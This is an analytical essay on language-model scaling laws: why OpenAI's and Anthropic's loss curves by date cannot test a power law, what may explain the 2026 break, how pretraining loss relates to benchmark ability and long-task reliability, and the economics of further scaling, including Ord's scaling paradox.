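### Why dates cannot test a law in model size

The 2020 and 2022 laws relate loss to parameters, data and compute, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published loss against date. If the loss of a company's models falls by 11 percent in a year, then under the 2020 exponent the company may have used ten times the compute with the same method, the same compute with a method ten times as efficient, or about three times the compute with a method about three times as efficient. A chart of loss against date would look the same in all three cases.

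Release date can be a poor proxy for model size. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released later, so on a chart by date the loss falls and then rises. A simpler explanation than worse pretraining is that GPT-4.5 was unusually large and that OpenAI then returned to smaller models.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5 with more pretraining, and suspects that both companies often continue training existing models. If the guess about Fable 5.2 is right, its 5 percent lower loss came from more training and perhaps better text, with no increase in parameters.

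Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would be a big improvement but would still mix the effects of compute with those of better methods. A proper test needs a series of models that differ in size but share the same text, tokens and training method. Companies train such series when they plan a large model, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published one with its loss record.

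Whether the trend is smooth or broken is therefore not evidence for or against the power law. If effective compute grows by a fixed factor each year, the 2020 law predicts that loss falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the yearly drop in nats gradually shrinks. A sudden acceleration in the decline means at least one assumption has failed. Effective compute may have started to grow faster, the exponent may have changed, or the losses may not be comparable.

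### How much effective compute the fall represents

OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 to about 0.76 with GPT-6.2. Under a power law without a floor, the increase in effective compute needed for that is the ratio of the two losses raised to the power 1/α. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, this is

(0.91 / 0.76)^20 ≈ 37

Subtracting a loss floor E changes the ratio to (0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E), which is larger. Nobody has published a floor for OpenAI's code, so the table uses several possible values. It also includes the Chinchilla exponent because fits with a floor usually have larger exponents.

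| Assumed floor (nats) | Effective compute needed with an exponent of 0.050 | Effective compute needed with an exponent of 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 times | 3 times |
| 0.2 | 115 times | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 1,060 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 560,000 times | 73 times |

The implied gain in effective compute rises with the floor and falls with the exponent, so the same 0.15-nat drop in loss could represent a modest gain or an implausibly large one. The figure of 37 illustrates what the 2020 law implies and is not an estimate of what OpenAI did.

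It is doubtful that either exponent applies. Kaplan and colleagues fitted 0.050 to web text, on which their models had losses well above 2 nats, and OpenAI's code is much more predictable than that. Even GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is far below the floor of 1.6 to 1.9 nats estimated for the text in the Chinchilla experiments, so the floor for this code must be lower, somewhere below 0.73.

A program repeats the same names and patterns many times, so a model that can look back over more of a file can predict the code more easily, whatever the model's size. The share of code in the training text can also change from one model to the next, and Raschka mentions choosing that share as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised the share, the loss on its code would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose, and the apparent exponent would be too large.

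Despite those doubts, the 2020 exponent of 0.050 helps to show how strange the break is. With that exponent, a fall in loss of 0.022 nats a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.6-fold a year, far below the growth in compute across the industry. A fall of 0.156 nats a year corresponds to about 45-fold growth, far above the industry's rate. Averaged over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, the rate is about 3.7-fold a year, close to the 4.3-fold growth in actual compute for notable models. By this estimate, OpenAI made ordinary progress over the whole period, but most of it came in the final nine months.

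### What happened in early 2026

The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord has suggested this about the shape of OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because all of them were predicting the same code and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss.

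The change in tokens is a more serious concern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, from cl100k to o200k, and Mowshowitz relays a worry that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If o200k's tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. OpenAI's progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the break smaller. But this can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

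Training choices can also change the loss without making the finished product better or worse. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan's examples include how far the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, whether the model has additional training objectives, and whether the format of the test text matches that of the training text. He says a legal or voluntary limit on loss could distort the measure through these choices. They would also distort a historical record if OpenAI changed them between models. However, a drop of 0.1 nats spread over several models would take quite a large change in training choices, and there is no direct evidence of one.

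Better training data is a more likely contributor. Patel and Han found that data had produced most of the measured efficiency gain since 2019, and the loss on a single company's code would be especially sensitive to more or better training code. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss it explains. Better data also doesn't explain why the improvement came so suddenly.

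The most discussed explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. The main evidence concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and interviews with the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

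The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause for the acceleration at Anthropic in a comment on the assessment, posted to the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on a broad index of ability began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same effect of reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's account of capability scores, but it can't explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, which Anthropic measures before that reinforcement learning.

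Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may include a one-time jump from the larger Mythos models, and that hiring may have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it as a major factor. dprkay also quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

A doubling of research speed, whatever its cause at Anthropic, is too small to account for OpenAI's break. If efficiency had been growing 1.9-fold a year, doubling the speed of research would raise that to about 3.6-fold. With compute growing 4.3-fold, effective compute would then grow about 15-fold a year, only a third of the 45-fold implied by the 2020 exponent. AI assistance is also a better explanation for the later models of 2026 than for the start of the break, because a model released in February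 or March 2026 depends mostly on research from 2025 or earlier. dprkay guesses that advances in pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in a model.

The remaining explanation is a backlog of improvements. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw believes OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements together, then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were about five or six months apart. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, so there was enough time for another run. gw calls this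 explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim it is certain.

This account explains more of the record than the others do. It explains both the flat years and the drop, and why the average rate over the whole period looks ordinary. It also explains why the break is much weaker for Anthropic, whose loss had never stopped falling. A general cause such as AI-assisted research should have produced similar breaks at both companies, unless OpenAI made far better use of it. Better data and AI assistance may well have added to OpenAI's fall, particularly in the second half of 2026, but neither is needed to explain why it began.

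If the backlog account is also right about what comes next, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly than 0.156 nats a year, because two years of saved-up improvements can be used only once. The internal model's loss of 0.732, compared with GPT-6.2's 0.761, shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but an unreleased model may be months ahead of the released ones and doesn't belong on the same timeline. If the loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, a backlog will no longer be enough to explain it.

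## Whether a small fall in loss is a small gain in ability

Each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the one before. This implies a shrinking gain in ability only if ability is roughly linear in loss, so that a fall of 0.1 nats adds as much ability at a loss of 1.9 as at a loss of 2.9. A scaling law describes only prediction error, so it can't show whether ability is linear in loss.

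Whether the gains in ability shrink depends on how ability is assumed to relate to loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.70, so each fall in nats is about 70 percent of the previous one. If ability rose in proportion to the fall in loss, its gains would shrink at the same rate. If ability were proportional to minus the logarithm of the reducible loss, every tenfold increase would add the same amount. If it were proportional to one divided by the reducible loss, each gain would be about 1.43 times the previous one. The formula fits the same models equally well in all three cases, so its fit is not evidence for any one of them.

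### What a hundredth of a nat is worth

A fall in loss of 0.01 nats per token makes a typical token about 1 percent more probable. These gains multiply across a passage. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-probability rises by 10 nats, so the model gives the passage about 22,000 (e^10) times its former probability.

Compression gives a third way to express the same change. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. At a loss of 0.76, about the latest value for OpenAI's code, 1,000 tokens take about 1,096 bits. Lowering the loss by 0.01 saves 14 bits, or 1.3 percent.

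None of these numbers measures ability. The factor of 22,000 compares the probabilities of one exact passage, which nobody needs the model to reproduce and to which even the better model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^326. Ability depends more on which tokens improve. If every token becomes 1 percent more probable, the model may write much as it did before. The average loss falls by the same 0.01 if one token's probability rises from 0.004 percent to 90 percent and the other 999 tokens stay as they were. If that token is the result of a calculation or the key step in a proof, the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

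The second case may be common in large models. Michaud and colleagues proposed that larger models mostly add rarer skills. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 barely lowers the average loss, however useful it is.

### How reliability compounds

Long tasks give another reason to doubt the linear premise. Suppose a task has t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing is p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task the model can finish at that rate:

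H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H the horizon length. The table gives H for a success rate of one half.

| Success rate per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Length of task finished half the time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point to the score on single steps but lets the model complete a task ten times longer. When mistakes are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the share of remaining mistakes that a model eliminates matters far more than the percentage points it gains. On a test of single steps, the model's score would rise slowly toward 100 percent and progress would seem to stall.

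The same calculation can start from task length and give the step accuracy required. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that each doubling needs a smaller improvement in step accuracy than the last. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires raising step accuracy from 91.7 to 95.8 percent, while going from 800 to 1,600 requires a rise of only 0.04 percentage points.

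Suppose, purely for illustration, that the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, although no law ties mistakes on tasks to loss in this way. Ten times the compute would then remove 30 percent of the mistakes and make the horizon 1.43 times longer. Because this improvement compounds, a model that could manage 100 steps would manage 143 after the first tenfold increase and 203 after the second. The gain would grow from 43 steps to 60 even as the gain in nats shrank. Doubling the horizon would still take about 90 times the compute.

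### An experiment on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep performing a simple task correctly. They supplied the plan and the knowledge so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter English words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

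Sinha and colleagues ran the task on two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion, and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. They did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

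This supports the claim that models with nearly equal scores on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones. It also shows that the formula was too optimistic, because accuracy dropped as the task went on. Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, whereas a model with constant 99 percent accuracy would have taken 69 turns to do so.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Accuracy also fell somewhat as the record grew longer, even when it contained no mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained more.

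Reasoning models, which Sinha and colleagues call thinking models, did not have this problem. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate work before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows each result as a constant error rate, calculated with the formula above.

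| Model (2025) | Steps completed at 80% success | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

All four would score above 99.8 percent on single steps, yet GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's. Reasoning made an even larger difference. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not get past six steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. That gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a scaling law for pretraining loss would not have predicted it.

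The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than the formula implies, and so does a single step that is beyond the model. If half of all tasks of some kind contain a step the model cannot do, better reliability on the other steps will never raise its success rate above half. But a model that can run its code, see an error and fix it, as a programmer does, will complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Their results are strong evidence against judging ability from short tests, but much weaker evidence about how fast useful task length grows with scale.

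### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its scores have a floor and a ceiling. To forecast a score, developers often fit a law that predicts loss from compute and then a second curve that turns loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach. The second curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a flattened S, and researchers often fit it to the loss on the benchmark's own questions. For a test with four possible answers, it might be

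score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−k(m − L)))

where L is the loss, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets the steepness. The next table uses invented values, k = 15 and m = 1.95, with losses from the Chinchilla formula for compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.34 | 25% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 29% |
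| 10^23 | 2.01 | 47% |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 72% |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 87% |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 93% |

The score rises most, by 25 points, between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, although the loss falls only half as much there as it does between 10^21 and 10^22. A reader might conclude from the first two rows alone that scale does little for this skill, or from the last two alone that scaling had stopped working. The score rises more slowly at the top because the test has no harder questions.

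Compounding helps explain the flat start, and why steady progress on individual tokens can look like a sudden jump in correct answers. If an answer requires ten correct tokens, a model that gets each one right half the time produces the full answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time.

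Forecasting is hard when small models score no better than chance, because their scores don't show where improvement will begin. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests small models on versions of the questions that include hints, which raises their scores above chance, and uses the results to predict how the largest models in the family will score without hints. Its formula allows the score to stay flat until an "emergence point", then rise along a sigmoid and level off below 100 percent.

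*Universal scaling law* (2026) gets nearly the same shape from a different formula. If a is the score from guessing, then the quantity

ln[(score − a) / (1 − score)]

follows a power law in scale. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, this fits about as well as a sigmoid.

### How well loss predicts task performance

Loss predicts task performance best when the training data stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, performed similarly on other tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cites evidence that, when the training data is fixed, it holds across different scales, training settings, network designs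 and even ways of splitting text into tokens.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives the relation a mathematical form. If L_x is the loss on one kind of text, L_y the loss on another, and E_x and E_y are their floors, then

L_y − E_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ

where K and κ are fitted constants. The relation held across many models and training settings, including on test sets where the models never reached high accuracy. It is a curve and not a straight line unless κ equals 1, so even one loss need not be linear in another. As the paper's subtitle says, the training data determines which curve a model follows.

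Changing the data can therefore make a forecast wrong. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted a separate sigmoid for every benchmark and every training dataset, because the link between loss and accuracy varied significantly with where the text came from, how it was selected and how strictly it was filtered. The link varied even when loss was measured on the benchmark's own material, so two models can predict the text of trivia answers equally well but differ in how often they answer correctly.

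Losses on many separate sets of text predict benchmark accuracy better than a single average loss, which leaves out much of the information in them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicted accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error, but the fit needed losses on more than 200 sets of text.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reach the most sceptical conclusion. They reanalyzed existing data on whether the losses of small models predict the task performance of larger ones. After a suitable transformation of the scores, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39 percent of cases. Harmless-looking changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, and on others it falls and then recovers.

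Loss may still have been useful in the other 61 percent, since a relation can be predictable without being straight. But the 39 percent figure is strong evidence against the premise that a given fall in loss produces a given gain in ability. The successes come mostly from controlled families of models that share their data, whereas frontier companies change their data, training methods and post-training from one model to the next.

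### OpenAI's loss thresholds

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's own code started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should be expected between about 0.70 and 0.68.

The next step is small when measured in nats. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 or 0.68 would raise the typical probability of the correct token from 47 percent to 50 or 51 percent. OpenAI's unreleased internal model, with a loss of 0.732, already achieves between a third and half of that reduction. If Pachocki is right, this gain of three or four percentage points will bring another large change in what models can do.

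The history gives this some support, since models with GPT-4's loss did not do research mathematics in 2023. But the loss of 0.76 may not have been the cause, because OpenAI had also spent three years improving post-training, and its models could reason at far greater length. A fairer comparison would be a model with GPT-4's loss and the latest post-training. GPT-5.2 had about that loss and was already much more capable than GPT-4.

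Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, so it will be more informative than the figure of 0.76, which OpenAI matched to a result it already had. But "transformative" is vague, so testing the forecast would require a list of abilities written down beforehand.

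### Equal losses and unequal scores

Anthropic answered with cases in which loss and ability diverged. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

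| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (nats) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, suggest that they use much the same base model as GPT-4o. On the index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

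Loss still seems to matter in these figures. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and it beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss 0.028 nats lower. If the whole difference came from pretraining, each hundredth of a nat added about 3.6 points. At that rate, the 0.002 nats between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of o3's 22 extra points. Post-training and longer reasoning must explain nearly all the rest.

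In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and calculated their base models' losses on text written after they had all been trained. He then used a linear formula to predict each reasoning model's ECI from its base model's loss and its own release date. The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores.

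At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52 percent of that pace did not depend on a lower loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web text instead of code, which slightly eases the worry that loss on code is an odd measure.

These results support the linear premise more than the benchmark studies do. On this index, over 18 months, a straight line in loss fits fairly well once the date is included. But the sample is small, and Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models. At OpenAI, loss barely changed for three years while abilities rose steeply, so well over half of the progress must have come from outside pretraining.

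The split matters for proposals to slow AI development by capping loss. Ivanov calculates that such a cap could at most halve the pace. Kaplan adds that a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous.

### METR's hypothesis about the 2026 break

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) showed a change in trend at that time. If a lower loss brings more ability, both indices should have started rising faster too.

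Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. They suggest that a model's results depend on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect of the two factors, whose balance has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

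This agrees well with Kaplan's table, where o1 and o3 gained 15 to 22 points at an unchanged loss, and with the earlier history. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up to roughly two or three times the previous rate when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The fourth, based on a set of coding problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may limit how much the newer skills help.

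The hypothesis requires a coincidence, because the indices could have stayed on a straight line through early 2026 only if progress in using output tokens slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. That could happen if OpenAI moved effort from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but no published evidence shows that it did. Researchers could test the idea by scoring old and new models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should show a break in the trend in 2026.

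The indices might also have missed a real acceleration. METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR says its December note was reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports, and its explanation is a plausible guess for now.

### Why capability scales have no natural unit

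A gain of 22 points on AECI sounds large, and a fall of 0.15 nats sounds small, but neither impression means much without a unit of ability to compare them with. Indices of this kind don't have one. Epoch AI builds its mathematics index from a formula for the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Adding 100 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, to match ECI. o3's score of 149 is 17 percent higher than GPT-4o's 127, but this does not mean o3 is 17 percent more able.

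Even the spacing of the scores depends on the formula. In the formula above, equal steps in θ multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors. If we used the odds as the scale instead, steady progress in θ would become exponential growth. Both scales give the same predictions for every question, so we can't tell from the data which is the true one.

Even on a scale with a real unit, equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in minutes of human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI takes its logarithm so that progress looks roughly linear. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much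 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, the number of steps in Sinha and colleagues' experiment measures the length of a task exactly, but doubling that length need not double anything else.

Changing the unit can make a gain look larger or smaller, but it can't change the order of two models. GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on AECI, so no rescaling will make the two rankings match. The order on an index also depends on which tests it includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on ECI, while Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

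## When a further tenfold increase pays for itself

A developer considering a larger model has to compare its cost with what it would earn, and neither loss nor benchmark scores come in dollars. Let V(C) be the value of a model with training compute C, meaning the money it brings in over its life minus the cost of serving it. If p is the price of one training operation, the developer gains V(C) − pC. This is largest where

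V′(C) = p

The left side is the value that one more operation adds. It depends on how much the operation lowers the loss and how much that reduction is worth, so the developer should keep scaling until the next reduction is worth only what it costs. By the earlier estimate, scaling from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP costs $390 million per 0.01-nat reduction in loss, so it pays for itself only if each such reduction adds more than that in value on average.

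A scaling law gives the cost of reducing a model's loss, but not the value of that reduction. Developers who agree on the law can therefore still disagree about whether to train the next model.

### If each tenfold increase adds the same value

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount of value, v. Then V = k ln C plus a constant, where k is v / ln 10, or about 0.43v. The slope is k / C, and setting it equal to p gives

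pC = k

The optimal amount to spend doesn't depend on the price of compute. If each tenfold increase is worth $1 billion, the developer should spend $434 million. When compute becomes ten times cheaper, the same $434 million buys ten times as much, so models keep improving, but only as fast as compute gets cheaper.

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) argues that scaling in general depends on such savings. The argument is strongest when value is logarithmic, because the developer then has no reason to raise its budget.

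A tenfold increase can pay for itself and still earn less than a smaller increase. A developer that now spends $100 million would pay another $900 million for $1 billion of extra value, a net gain of $100 million. Raising spending to only $434 million would bring a net gain of about $303 million. A developer that already spends more than $111 million would lose money on the full tenfold increase if the extra value were still $1 billion.

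### If value grows as a power of compute

Now suppose that V = kC^θ, so that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by 10^θ. Setting the slope equal to p and multiplying both sides by C gives

pC = θV

If θ is below 1, the developer should spend a share θ of the value the model creates. Optimal spending is then proportional to p^(−θ/(1−θ)), where p is the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper, total spending rises because the extra compute creates enough value to justify a bigger budget.

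| θ | Value multiplied by, for ten times the compute | Best share of value to spend | Highest current share at which a full tenfold step pays | Spending multiplied by, if compute becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 20% | 6.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 50% | 24% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 80% | 59% | 10,000 |

At θ = 0.05, the developer behaves almost as if value were logarithmic. At θ = 0.8, a tenfold fall in price would justify a budget 10,000 times larger, which no company could raise. These figures are for a tenfold increase in compute. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute, so at θ = 0.5 it would be worth ten times as much as the original model.

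If θ is above 1, returns increase, and the budget where V′(C) = p gives the lowest profit instead of the highest. Small models lose money, but beyond a break-even size each enlargement adds more profit than the one before. Under the formula, only an outside limit, such as a shortage of chips, electricity, text or capital, can end the growth.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that year and tripling the amount annually, at a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the industry would reach about 300 gigawatts, and several trillion dollars a year, by 2029. He thought AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 percent a year, which is far too little to support compute that triples every year for long.

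### How valuable a fall in loss would have to be

The exponent θ combines the scaling law with the value of a lower loss. Suppose value is proportional to the inverse of the loss raised to some power δ:

V ∝ (1 / L)^δ

Under the 2020 law for compute, 1 / L is proportional to C^0.050, so V is proportional to C^(0.050δ) and θ = 0.050δ. Returns therefore increase only if δ is above 20. Halving the loss would then have to make the model more than a million times as valuable, and cutting it by 1 percent would have to add at least 22 percent to the model's value.

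The requirement is easier to meet if value grows as the inverse of the reducible loss raised to a power δ. With the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 for compute, value then grows as compute to the power θ = 0.154δ. Returns increase only if δ exceeds about 6.5, which means that halving the reducible loss would have to multiply value by more than 90.

The size of δ depends on customers and markets, and scaling laws do not rule out a high value, even though these demands sound extreme. As loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.91 to 0.76, models went from helping with homework to proving new theorems, although post-training contributed a great deal to that change.

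### Ord's scaling paradox

In the Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord starts from the same 2020 equations. He defines accuracy as the inverse of the loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 0.050 power of compute, which is slower than taking the square root of compute four times in a row.

Under the scaling law, the compute required to reach a given accuracy grows as the 20th power of that accuracy. The data required grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th.

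Ord then compares these powers with those that computer scientists meet. They usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. A problem whose cost grew as the 20th power would rarely count as tractable in practice. Better algorithms do not rescue the situation in his account, because they divide the cost by a constant and leave the power alone. (Switching to Chinchilla's split of compute is one improvement that did change the exponent.)

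Ord also notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that each was clearly better. He points out that in most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Under the 2020 law, that increase lowers the loss by 19 percent and raises accuracy, as he defines it, by 24 percent. He concludes that the scaling laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

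Ord finds a poor return per unit of resources, but he accepts that progress over time has been impressive, and he explains why developers were right to be excited anyway. The largest training runs in 2020 were so cheap that companies could afford runs that cost thousands of times more. Even an extremely expensive project might be worth it if the result could replace more than half of human labor.

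Ord also concedes that financial returns might rise so quickly with technical quality that they "still scale very well" with resources, even though quality does not. If financial returns grew more than proportionally to resources, he writes, marginal returns would increase, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. In the terms used above, Ord's argument gives the exponent that links compute to loss, and he concedes that δ might exceed 20.

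### Whether the inverse of loss is the right measure

The 20th power comes partly from the scaling law and partly from Ord's choice of measure. Other measures of the same models give very different powers.

| Measure of quality | Law | Increase in compute needed to double the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the loss | 2020, no floor | About 1 million times |
| Inverse of the loss | Chinchilla | Impossible once the loss is below 3.38 nats |
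| Inverse of the reducible loss | Chinchilla | About 90 times |
| Inverse of the loss, raised to the 20th power | 2020, no floor | 2 times |

The last measure ranks the models in the same order as Ord's and makes quality proportional to compute, though nobody would naturally choose it. As with the capability indices, we cannot tell from the data which measure is the true one.

The second row shows why Ord says the Chinchilla results make scaling look worse "if anything". With a floor of 1.69 nats, the inverse of the loss cannot exceed 0.59, however much compute a developer buys. But the floor reflects the unpredictability of text, so it seems unfair to count it as a model's inaccuracy. Subtracting the floor first, as Lu does when calculating the compute needed for a target loss, lowers the power from 20 to about 6.5.

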